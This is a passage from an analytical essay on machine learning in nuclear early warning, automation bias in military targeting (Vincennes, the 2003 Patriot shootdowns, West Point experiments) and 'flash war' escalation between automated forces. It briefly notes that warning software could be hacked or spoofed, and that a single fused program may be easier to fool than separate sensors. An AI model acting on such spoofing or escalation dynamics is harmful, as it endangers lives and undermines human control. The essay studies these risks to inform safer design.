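| An independent second sensor agrees | 49% | 99.9% |
| An independent second sensor detects nothing | 0.001% | 1% |
| A second display repeats the output of the same faulty software | 0.1% | 50% |

In 1979 and 1980, officers saw an alarm on one screen, but working sensors detected no attack. Even in a crisis, that evidence would have lowered the chance of attack from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. But a leader facing a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack might still find it hard to do nothing.

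Petrov's point about the five missiles works in the same way. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The small number would cut the probability that an alarm during a crisis is real from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. This wouldn't have helped at NORAD, where the false displays showed hundreds or thousands of missiles.

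The crisis figures assume that the false alarm rate stays the same. In a real crisis it might well rise, because more aircraft and missiles would be moving about and because, as Schelling feared, frightened governments may tell their officers to accept weaker evidence. If false alarms occurred once in 100 days instead of once in 1,000, an alarm on a crisis day would mean a 9 per cent chance of attack. A leader who took account of the increased danger of attack, but not of his own system's higher false alarm rate, would greatly overestimate the threat.

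### When two sensors share a fault

American designers paired satellites with ground radars because satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects. A cloud that reflects sunlight should therefore not trigger both. Hart and Goldwater considered this pairing fundamental to the system.

Two sensors can still share a computer, a communications line or a programmer's mistake. If every false alarm comes from a shared fault, a second alarm adds no information, as in the last row of the table. Even a partly shared fault makes the second alarm much weaker evidence. Suppose that whenever the first sensor gives a false alarm, there is a 10 per cent chance that the second does too. Two alarms in a crisis then mean a 91 per cent chance of attack instead of 99.9 per cent, so the chance that both are wrong rises from one in 1,000 to almost one in ten. The officers would have no way to tell from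 the alarms which of these chances applied.

The 1980 fault was in the equipment that sent out the warnings, so better satellites or radars would not have prevented it. It was harmless largely because some of the data reached the command posts by a separate path. A new system that merged every signal into one assessment and removed the separate paths would make such a fault harder to notice.

### What machine learning changes

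There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so a program that learns from examples has no real one to learn from. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train such a system on simulated data. They do have records of many real launches, including tests and space flights, from which software can learn quite well what a missile looks like, but those records don't show what the start of a nuclear war looks like.

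Officers rejected the 1979 alarm because the sensors, which were not part of the simulation, had detected nothing. A program trained on the Pentagon's simulated attacks might well have classified the test scenario as a perfect match, because it was exactly the kind of attack the program had learned to recognise.

Software trained on data can also fail in conditions the data did not cover. The alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that caused the 1983 false alarm was unusual, and a year of recordings might contain nothing like it. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives a false alarm on fewer than one day in 1,000, its owner would have to test it for about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without one. No amount of peacetime testing could confirm that it would detect 99 per cent of real attacks.

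The confidence level a program attaches to an alarm can also mislead operators. A program is well calibrated if nine in ten of the alarms it labels 90 per cent certain turn out to be real. Nobody can check this for nuclear attacks because every alarm so far has been false, including those labelled "high confidence". The figure also depends on the mix of examples in training. If half the training examples were attacks, a program with the error rates above would learn to put the chance of attack after an alarm at 99.9 per cent, which is correct for that mix. On a quiet day in the real world, the chance is 0.1 per cent. An operator who sees only "99.9%" may not know that it assumes attacks are as common as they were in training.

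Horowitz adds that enemies or third parties might hack the software or spoof it by feeding its sensors false signals. An enemy would rarely want a nuclear power to believe it was under attack, though a third party might. An enemy planning a real attack would gain more from causing repeated false alarms, so that officers would ignore the next one. Brown worried in 1980 that accidental alarms could have this effect. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the command posts, which seemed confused even after recognising the false data, could have coped with a real attack that followed.

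An attacker would need to fake both heat and a moving object to fool a satellite and a radar together. Hacking one program that combined data from both sensors might be easier.

### Warnings before any launch

Software might also try to predict an attack from troop movements, communications and other intelligence, much as the Soviet Union's VRYAN computer system did in the early 1980s. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) reports that about 300 agents watched 292 indicators, including whether Americans were moving their founding documents out of the National Archives. The computer then used the results to estimate whether to strike first.

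Such a forecast can be dangerous even if it does not trigger a strike by itself. It could raise *p*, making a later false alarm from a satellite look far more believable. The leaders might then think they had two independent warnings, when they believed the satellite alarm mostly because of the forecast.

According to the National Security Archive (2019), American commanders in the Cold War wanted the option of a pre-emptive strike if they received "strategic warning", or signs that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. Participants in workshops held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute doubted that any state would strike pre-emptively on an algorithm's forecast alone. They expected leaders to wait for tangible evidence, such as a launch on the warning screens. Rautenbach is less sure, since waiting for a launch would defeat the purpose of buying a system to predict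 one. The participants' view seems more likely to hold in peacetime, but Rautenbach's objection is serious when a government already believes it will lose its missiles if it waits.

### Would better software have ended these alarms sooner?

There is a good case that better software would have prevented some past false alarms. A program that accounted for the moon's position could have discarded the echoes at Thule. One with a catalogue of objects in orbit might have identified the falling rocket body off Oregon, and one that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its sensor data could have blocked the false missiles of 1980 before any crews started their engines. In 1995, giving the radar crews a database of announced launches might have been enough. None of these programs needs advanced AI. After June 1980, NORAD did add programs that traced each message through the system.

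Agahi suggests that machine learning could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and spot unusual readings that mean a sensor is faulty. Rautenbach cites research suggesting that it could help radars tell missiles from other objects. Relying on people has weaknesses too, because they get tired and bored watching screens on which almost nothing happens.

The PBS account argues that warning systems are valuable above all because they reassured leaders in the United States and Russia that they were not under attack. This fits the American cases well. Without working satellites and radars to check, the officers of 1979 would have had no evidence against the missiles on their screens. A country with few or old sensors has less evidence to help it recognize a false alarm.

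Better software would sometimes have saved little time. In November 1979, officers noticed the first contradictions within a minute and reached a firm judgement within six or eight, so even perfect software could have saved only a few minutes. In 1983, a program trained to distrust the type of reflection that caused the false alarm would have helped, but only if somebody had already known about that reflection. On 6 June 1980, the software installed to detect the error did not detect it in time.

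The design that best combines software with human judgment would let software compare the sensors and flag contradictions, while officers kept direct access to each sensor's data by a separate route. It would be safest to use the software freely to reject alarms and much more cautiously to confirm them. Even then, a program that rejects alarms too readily might miss a real attack, a risk that a government relying on launch on warning would be unwilling to accept.

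### Estimates of the yearly risk

A simple estimate of the risk multiplies three things:

yearly risk = serious alarms per year × chance that an alarm survives the checks × chance that leaders then launch

Only the rate of serious alarms has much data behind it. The four threat assessment conferences in 18 months amount to about 2.7 a year. If one serious alarm in 100 survived the checks and leaders launched in one in ten of those cases, the risk of a launch would be 0.27 per cent a year. If the figures were one in 1,000 and one in 100, it would be 0.0027 per cent. Both pairs of figures are consistent with the historical record.

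In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the yearly chance that a false alarm would lead the United States or Russia to launch a nuclear attack, based partly on American alarm records. Their central estimate was roughly 1 per cent, with a range from a few hundredths of a per cent to several per cent. The result depends heavily on whether leaders might launch in response to a false alarm at any time or only during a crisis.

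Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate covers a different danger, a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis that ends in full-scale nuclear war, with or without a false alarm. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis and assumed that one in three such events would do so. He put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in the crisis at 10 to 50 per cent, and used the same range for the chance that this would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. The count of events comes from history, and the other inputs are mostly judgement.

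Decades without a nuclear war do little to narrow these ranges, because even a risk of 1 per cent a year would leave a 67 per cent chance of getting through 40 years without one. The record of individual alarms is also inconclusive. Even if each of the four serious American alarms of 1979 and 1980 had carried a 10 per cent chance of a launch, there would have been about a two in three chance of all four ending harmlessly.

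## Does a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

Human supervisors catch some of the machine's mistakes, but there is very little public evidence of how many they catch in real operations. The officers who rejected the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 were used to false alarms and had working sensors to check them against. An analyst who reviews target proposals has a harder job, because most proposals may well be correct and the evidence for checking them may come from the same software.

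People also make serious mistakes when the machine's data are accurate or when they work without a machine. A fair test of supervision must therefore compare it with what people would do alone.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A sailor on a frigate might see a fast boat approaching but not report it because the software has not marked it as a threat. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. The frigate's captain might fire at a patrol aircraft because her screen labelled it a missile.

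The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable than one's own judgement. A captain who dismissed a correct missile warning could lose her ship.

Either tendency is hard to diagnose from a single accident. If a system is right 98 per cent of the time, an officer who accepts its advice is usually acting sensibly, even when that advice turns out to be wrong. He is biased only if he relies on the system more than its accuracy and the stakes justify.

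Time pressure and heavy workloads make supervision worse because people have less chance to look for contrary evidence. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes a hypothetical case in which software alerts a commander that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that links Poland to Lithuania. With only minutes to respond, he cannot verify the alert, and his approval becomes a formality. This is a prediction, though, and Petrov rejected the computer's report when he also had only minutes.

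Accurate machines can be harder to supervise than poor ones. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose checking a proposal properly takes ten minutes. If one proposal in 50 is wrong, a reviewer has to work for more than eight hours, on average, to find a mistake. If one in 500 is wrong, it takes about two working weeks. Few people would stay alert for that long, and a commander short of staff would be tempted to shorten the checks. A reviewer who checks less carefully finds fewer mistakes, which makes the machine look better than it is.

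### The catch rate

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and gets 2 per cent of them, or 20, wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let four through, while those who catch 20 per cent let 16 through. In both cases, headquarters could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike.

The number of proposals reviewers reject does not measure their catch rate either. One reviewer might reject exactly the 20 wrong proposals, while another rejects 20 at random and catches less than one error on average. Their records would look the same until someone investigated the targets.

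A more accurate system can even lead to more wrong strikes if people start trusting it too much.

| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 proposals | Share that reviewers catch | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 2% | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 20% | 4 |

If an upgrade halves the system's errors but the share that reviewers catch falls from 80 to 20 per cent, twice as many errors get through as before. The system would have to cut its errors to a quarter of the original number to make up for the less careful reviewers.

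A second reviewer, like a second sensor, helps only if the two miss different errors. If each independently catches 80 per cent of the errors, fewer than one error per 1,000 proposals gets past both. But two reviewers using the same outdated map may miss the same errors.

### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once and display the data to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that Aegis worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

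The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. A crew member checked the plane's identification signal, and his console registered a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending that code. The crew member's check stayed aimed at the airfield as the plane flew away, so he may have picked up another aircraft. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial plane, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label, and the aircraft did not answer radio warnings.

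The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. In the last 20 or 30 seconds, a crew member began reporting that the plane was descending, as it might if it were attacking. It was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. The investigators could not explain the crew member's mistake.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a mix-up that may account for some of it. Rogers asked about the plane by its computer-generated track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. But the computer had given the airliner a different number and assigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf, so the answer he heard described the jet.

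Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that these errors changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the plane would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was a naval officer defending another naval officer's decision, but he accepted that the equipment could have helped more and recommended better displays, including a way to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

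The accident shows that a crew under stress can build a false picture from largely accurate data, especially if the equipment makes it easy to confuse one aircraft with another. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat it as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. But in the official investigation, Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. So the crew had no correct label to reject, and we cannot tell from this case whether they would have believed one.

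The captain of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, is a better example of misplaced trust. He judged the aircraft to be an airliner because his radar showed it climbing and he detected no electronic emissions from a fighter. He didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture than he had.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that three crew members died. One aircraft had been classified as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

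The Patriot batteries operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. This would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of fighting the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and poor communications left some batteries relying mostly on their own information. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly to fight ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

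The software's error rate depends on what one counts. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But the US Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements were friendly fire, which matches two out of eleven. When the software prompted an operator to fire, the chance that it was wrong was closer to one in five, though he might have watched thousands of friendly aircraft cross the screen without incident and concluded that it was almost never wrong.

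The operators' presence did not save the two aircraft. The case is weaker evidence for automation bias as a habit of mind, because the operators had been told to trust the software and were partly following instructions. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction and would blame the senior officers who write such procedures. Crews also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, so the case doesn't show that they should have switched the automation off.

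The Board recommended giving operators more control. According to *not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the Army laboratory's team agreed but also wanted the Army to reconsider how much expertise crews needed. The Vincennes is a good reason to do both, since its crew had full control and still shot down an airliner.

### Experiments with aids that are sometimes wrong

In a laboratory study published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a monitoring task. Some worked alone, and others had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better overall. Participants with the aid missed events it did not flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct.

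The last finding matters most for military supervision because it suggests that giving people good contrary evidence is not enough if they have stopped looking at it. But the study doesn't show that aids make people worse at every task. An aid can still help if people would make many more mistakes without it.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether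 they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners learn enough to be impressed by AI before they learn to see its limits.

However, some of the advice was right, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake, and the figures alone can't show whether the people who switched least were well calibrated or too stubborn. There is some evidence in the study that knowledge helped. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, out of all those that either corrected or created one, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. The result is uncertain at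 the top of the scale, where there are few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

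In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer, and the public 18.2 per cent. These figures seem to include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so had no reason to switch. During practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If they were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets who started with the right answer gave it up about 11 per cent of the time, and members of the public about 35 per cent.

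That would be a catch rate of almost 90 per cent for the cadets, but a real headquarters should not count on matching it. The participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees a box around the object from the start. Mistakes were also common in the test, where the advice was wrong about half the time. And the test could not measure errors of omission, because nobody had to notice anything the AI had left out.

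Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This comparison is doubtful because the number of trials suggests that the "rejections" include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

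Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it is sensible to trust a tested system more. But in this experiment both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong, so the description did not help the cadets judge the advice. An army that exaggerated how well it had tested its software could mislead careful officers in the same way.

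It is unclear whether training explains the cadets' better results. They knew more about AI than the public did, but AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The statistical model may have missed an effect that rises and then falls, like the one in the earlier survey. The cadets had also chosen a military career and volunteered for the study for a small amount of course credit. They took the test three years after the public did. Experienced officers might do better or worse.

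Other recent military research has mostly measured attitudes toward AI. Surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow suggest that some military groups trust AI in principle but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen. An officer with such views can still approve a wrong target at the end of a long shift.

### How well do people do alone?

The practice rounds are evidence that people make mistakes without a machine. There was no time limit, nothing was hidden, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Yet the public did barely better than chance, and the cadets were wrong almost a quarter of the time. Following an adviser may be reasonable for someone who is guessing.

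Horowitz notes that tired, angry or poorly trained people make fatal mistakes in war, and that algorithms might do better. In 2003, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

In the catch-rate example, careless reviewers let 16 errors through. That is a large improvement if staff working without software would have chosen 50 wrong targets out of 1,000, but worse if they would have chosen ten. Outsiders cannot tell which case applies unless the armed force publishes the error rate of people working alone and the share of errors its reviewers catch, as well as its software's accuracy.

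The number of targets matters too. Suppose that staff working alone choose 100 targets a day and get five wrong, while the machine and its careless reviewers choose 1,000 and get 16 wrong. With the machine, each strike is less likely to be a mistake, but there are more than three times as many mistakes a day, and any of them could provoke the other side.

### Does experience correct the bias?

Horowitz expects people to overrate a technology, then underrate it, and finally judge it accurately. The same stages apply to the people who supervise it. He thinks automation bias is most dangerous in the first stage, when people expect more from the technology than it can do, and he calls the excessive doubt of the second stage a "trust gap".

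He illustrates the trust gap with Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although faster breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. This preference probably hurt their army. He also cites a survey of soldiers who preferred air support from crewed aircraft over drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

Horowitz calls the model notional and accepts that some technologies, such as DVD players, did not go through a cycle of hype and disappointment. His survey with Kahn does not directly confirm the model's three stages, which start with too much trust. In the survey, people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most, those with little knowledge relied on it less, and those with the most knowledge relied on it least. The survey and the model could still be compatible, since the survey compares individuals at a single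 time and the model follows a whole community over years, but the survey did not track how anyone's reliance changed as they learned.

Patriot is a harder test for the theory. By 2003 the Army had trained crews on it for well over a decade, and exercises had repeatedly shown that its friend-or-foe system worked poorly. Yet the crews had learned to trust the software. An organisation's experience helps an operator only if it changes what his instructors teach him.

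Supervisors also need to find out when they were wrong. An analyst who approves a strike on a building may never learn who was inside, so he might know very little about the software's accuracy even after a thousand strikes. A reviewer may also spend a year learning the weaknesses of one version of the software, only for the contractor to replace it.

Training could make up for some of this. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective methods make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. The software's explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI.

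People who work in nuclear warning tend to learn to distrust their systems, because every alarm so far has been false. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap here could be a useful hedge against automation bias. It would be safest in a country whose leaders could wait for more evidence. In a country that relied on launch on warning, commanders might worry that the same doubt would cause a dangerous delay and try to train it out of their officers.

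## Can two automated forces start a fight that neither side ordered?

Two automated forces could in principle start such a fight if both sides let machines strike back at the other's ships, aircraft or bases without human approval, and if each strike did more damage than the one before. No such case is publicly known. The automatic defences now in service mostly shoot down incoming missiles and drones, which gives the other side little to retaliate for. The available evidence points more to a slower danger, in which people misread what a machine has done and order the next step themselves.

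### The flash-war argument

A flash war is a hypothetical conflict that automated forces escalate faster than people can intervene. The idea is closely associated with Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon. He models it on high-speed trading, in which rival firms' programs buy and sell within thousandths of a second. According to AI and Faith's review of his book *Army of None*, he chose this comparison because trading and combat are both fast contests between adversaries in complex settings that nobody controls.

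Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces have to speed up to keep pace with one another, and that their machines might then escalate in ways people would struggle to control. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that regulators can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe.

Each side's software might work exactly as its designers intended and still cause a disaster when it interacts with the other side's. Neither side could test for this in advance, because no government would lend its military software to a rival.

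### The crash of 6 May 2010

The main precedent is the American "flash crash". CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official inquiry by staff of the two federal market regulators, traces the crash to a mutual fund company that began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. These contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. Prices were already unusually volatile that day, and buyers were becoming scarce.

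The company used a program that was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 4,500. If they then passed contracts back and forth and pushed the volume to 100,000, the target would rise to 9,000. Heavy trading therefore led to more selling, even when the trading was a sign of panic.

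The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

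The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:08.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law probably overstates the part high-frequency trading programs played in the crash when it calls them the primary drivers. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, and found that the most active high-speed traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

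This makes the crash a better model for a flash war in one respect, because ordinary trading methods helped cause a disaster without breaking down. But it is a worse model in another respect, because the trouble started with a person ordering an unusually large sale, not with machines reacting to each other.

### War has no exchange to stop it

Every E-mini trade goes through one exchange, so the exchange could stop all the traders at once. None of them lost anything by pausing, because their rivals had to pause too. As the Center points out, combat has no central authority that can stop everyone like this. If a frigate switched off its gun for five seconds while a missile approached at 300 metres a second, the missile would get 1.5 kilometres closer.

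The exchanges could also undo some of the damage. According to the SEC, they agreed that evening to cancel trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from the earlier price, which affected 286 securities. Two governments could not undo the sinking of a ship in this way, even if they agreed to stop shooting. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June regulators approved a rule to halt trading in a stock on every American exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

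Market crashes also tend to slow on their own because very cheap shares attract buyers, whereas damage in war is more likely to create a desire for revenge. Leaders who never wanted the fight have a strong reason to stop it, but first they have to find out that it has started and believe that the other side wants to stop too.

In other ways, war is less prone to sudden collapse than a market, because weapons must travel and be resupplied. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to reach a target 50 kilometres away, and a ship that has fired all its missiles must return to port for more. These limits apply less to cyber and electronic attacks. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, argues that defenders against such attacks will have to let machines respond by themselves, because a defence that waits for a person would fail. A flash war is therefore easiest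 to imagine between computer networks, or between forces already within range of each other.

### Thirty replies

In the simplest model of escalation, each reply is a constant multiple of the one before. If every reply is 1.2 times as large as the last, the 30th is about 237 times as large as the original incident (1.2^30). If every reply is 0.8 times as large as the last, the exchange dies away.

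| Size of each reply compared with the last | After 10 replies | After 30 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 times | 6.2 | 237 |

The table omits the time between replies. The 237-fold increase takes five minutes if the replies come every ten seconds, and seven and a half days if they come every six hours. The escalation is driven by the size of the replies, but when they come too quickly, people have no chance to change that size.

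Suppose leaders on both sides need a day to learn what is happening and order smaller replies. At one reply every six hours, there have been four replies by then, and the latest is twice the size of the original incident. In the fast case, suppose leaders can act within six minutes, about as long as Blair allowed for officers to reach a president and brief him. By then there have been 36 replies, and the latest is more than 700 times the size of the original incident.

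Speed does not do this harm when each reply is smaller than the last. If each reply is 0.8 times the size of the one before and a reply comes every ten seconds, the blows shrink to about a tenth of the original size in 100 seconds, possibly before any minister has heard of the exchange. All the blows together, including the first, add up to five times the original incident.

Retaliation can escalate even if neither side wants it to. Two governments might both program their forces to return exactly the damage they suffer. If each side's sensors overestimate that damage by 20 per cent, each reply will do 1.2 times as much damage as the last, and both governments will believe they are responding in proportion.

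One side can stop the escalation alone if it holds back enough. If one side replies with 1.5 times the force it receives and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 1.2. If the second side cuts its replies to 0.6 times, each pair multiplies the force by 0.9 and the exchange dies out. The second side would have to take heavier blows than it gave, a policy that is hard to program in advance and even harder to defend in public.

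The model leaves out two limits that would often end the exchange early. First, many machines will not be authorised to return fire. If both sides automate only their defences, one side's interceptor meets the other's missile and the exchange ends there, unless a person orders another shot. Second, missiles run out. If an incident starts with one missile and each ship has 20 that it can fire without new orders, no reply can reach 237. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many offensive weapons each government lets its machines fire without human approval, as well as on how fast the machines are.

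### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia. China was the strongest power in the region, while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. The players represented the governments and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

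In the Sasakawa foundation's account of the moves, China first announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

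China next blockaded Japan, and its AI sent a single destroyer to close a single port. The American side was baffled and saw no point in it. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

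Those were the first human deaths in the game. Wong says the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy only other robots without anyone caring, but after people died "it was a different game". China launched an all-out missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

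RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves supports an explanation based on a disagreement about targets at least as well. China's side thought uncrewed ships and aircraft were low-risk targets, the allies disagreed, and that disagreement led to the decision to sink the crewed submarine. No move in the sequence would clearly have gone differently if the machines had been slower.

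RAND also suggests that the safest arrangement has people making the decisions and machines doing most of the fighting. People can hold back, and they have less reason to retaliate when they lose a machine rather than a person. The most dangerous arrangement is the reverse, with machines deciding and people in the line of fire. In the game, the allies were closer to the safest arrangement and China to the most dangerous. But China also had more aggressive aims, so the effect of its machines can't be separated from the effect of its policy on the basis of one game. The allies' restraint also had a drawback, because it let China decide when to escalate.

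The outcome of any single game depends on its players, and RAND's also depended on guesses about how future machines would behave. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using combat wargames to answer political questions such as how to control escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected AI players to escalate a border crisis between two nuclear powers, but the crisis in their game stopped short of war. RAND's game is better evidence that this kind of misunderstanding can happen than of how often it would.

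### Signals that the other side cannot read

Governments in a crisis use military moves to send messages. They sail a warship closer to show resolve, or turn it away to show that they want to calm things down. These messages work only if the other side believes somebody intended the moves.

If a drone fires on a frigate, the captain cannot tell from the attack whether an admiral ordered it or software misidentified her ship. The other government may call to say that the drone malfunctioned, but it would have good reason to say the same if it had ordered the attack, so the call alone is weak evidence. Grounding every drone of that type would be more convincing, because an attacker would not want to give them up. Horowitz has proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, partly to give governments a place to share such information.

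RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, particularly attempts to de-escalate. A ship that turns away may be trying to de-escalate or moving to a better firing position, and both look the same on radar. Breaking Defense reports that existing rules of the road at sea and in the air are ambiguous, inadequate or inapplicable for uncrewed craft, which makes it harder for a crew to recognise unusual behaviour.

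In RAND's game, players changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. A government that sets its missile defences to fire automatically is telling the enemy that nobody will hesitate. But the enemy cannot see the setting or check an announcement about it. China's lack of reaction to the exercise around the Senkakus might mean the signal failed, or that it worked and China chose to be careful.

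Sending people into danger is a clearer signal than sending drones because it puts lives at risk. RAND found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although allies may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment. A government that sends only drones may not care enough to risk lives, or it may now use drones for everything.

The value of a lost machine is just as uncertain. Its owner may write it off as equipment or treat its destruction as an attack on the nation's armed forces. The attacker has to guess which, and in the RAND game China guessed wrong. Software could not predict the owner's reaction from the drone's price, because the reaction depends on where the drone was, what it was doing and how humiliated the owner feels.

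People can lose track of what is happening in such a crisis even without fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history of a flash war in which neither side had deployed them. In their story, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange, and nobody is completely sure afterwards what caused the war.

### A radar with two jobs

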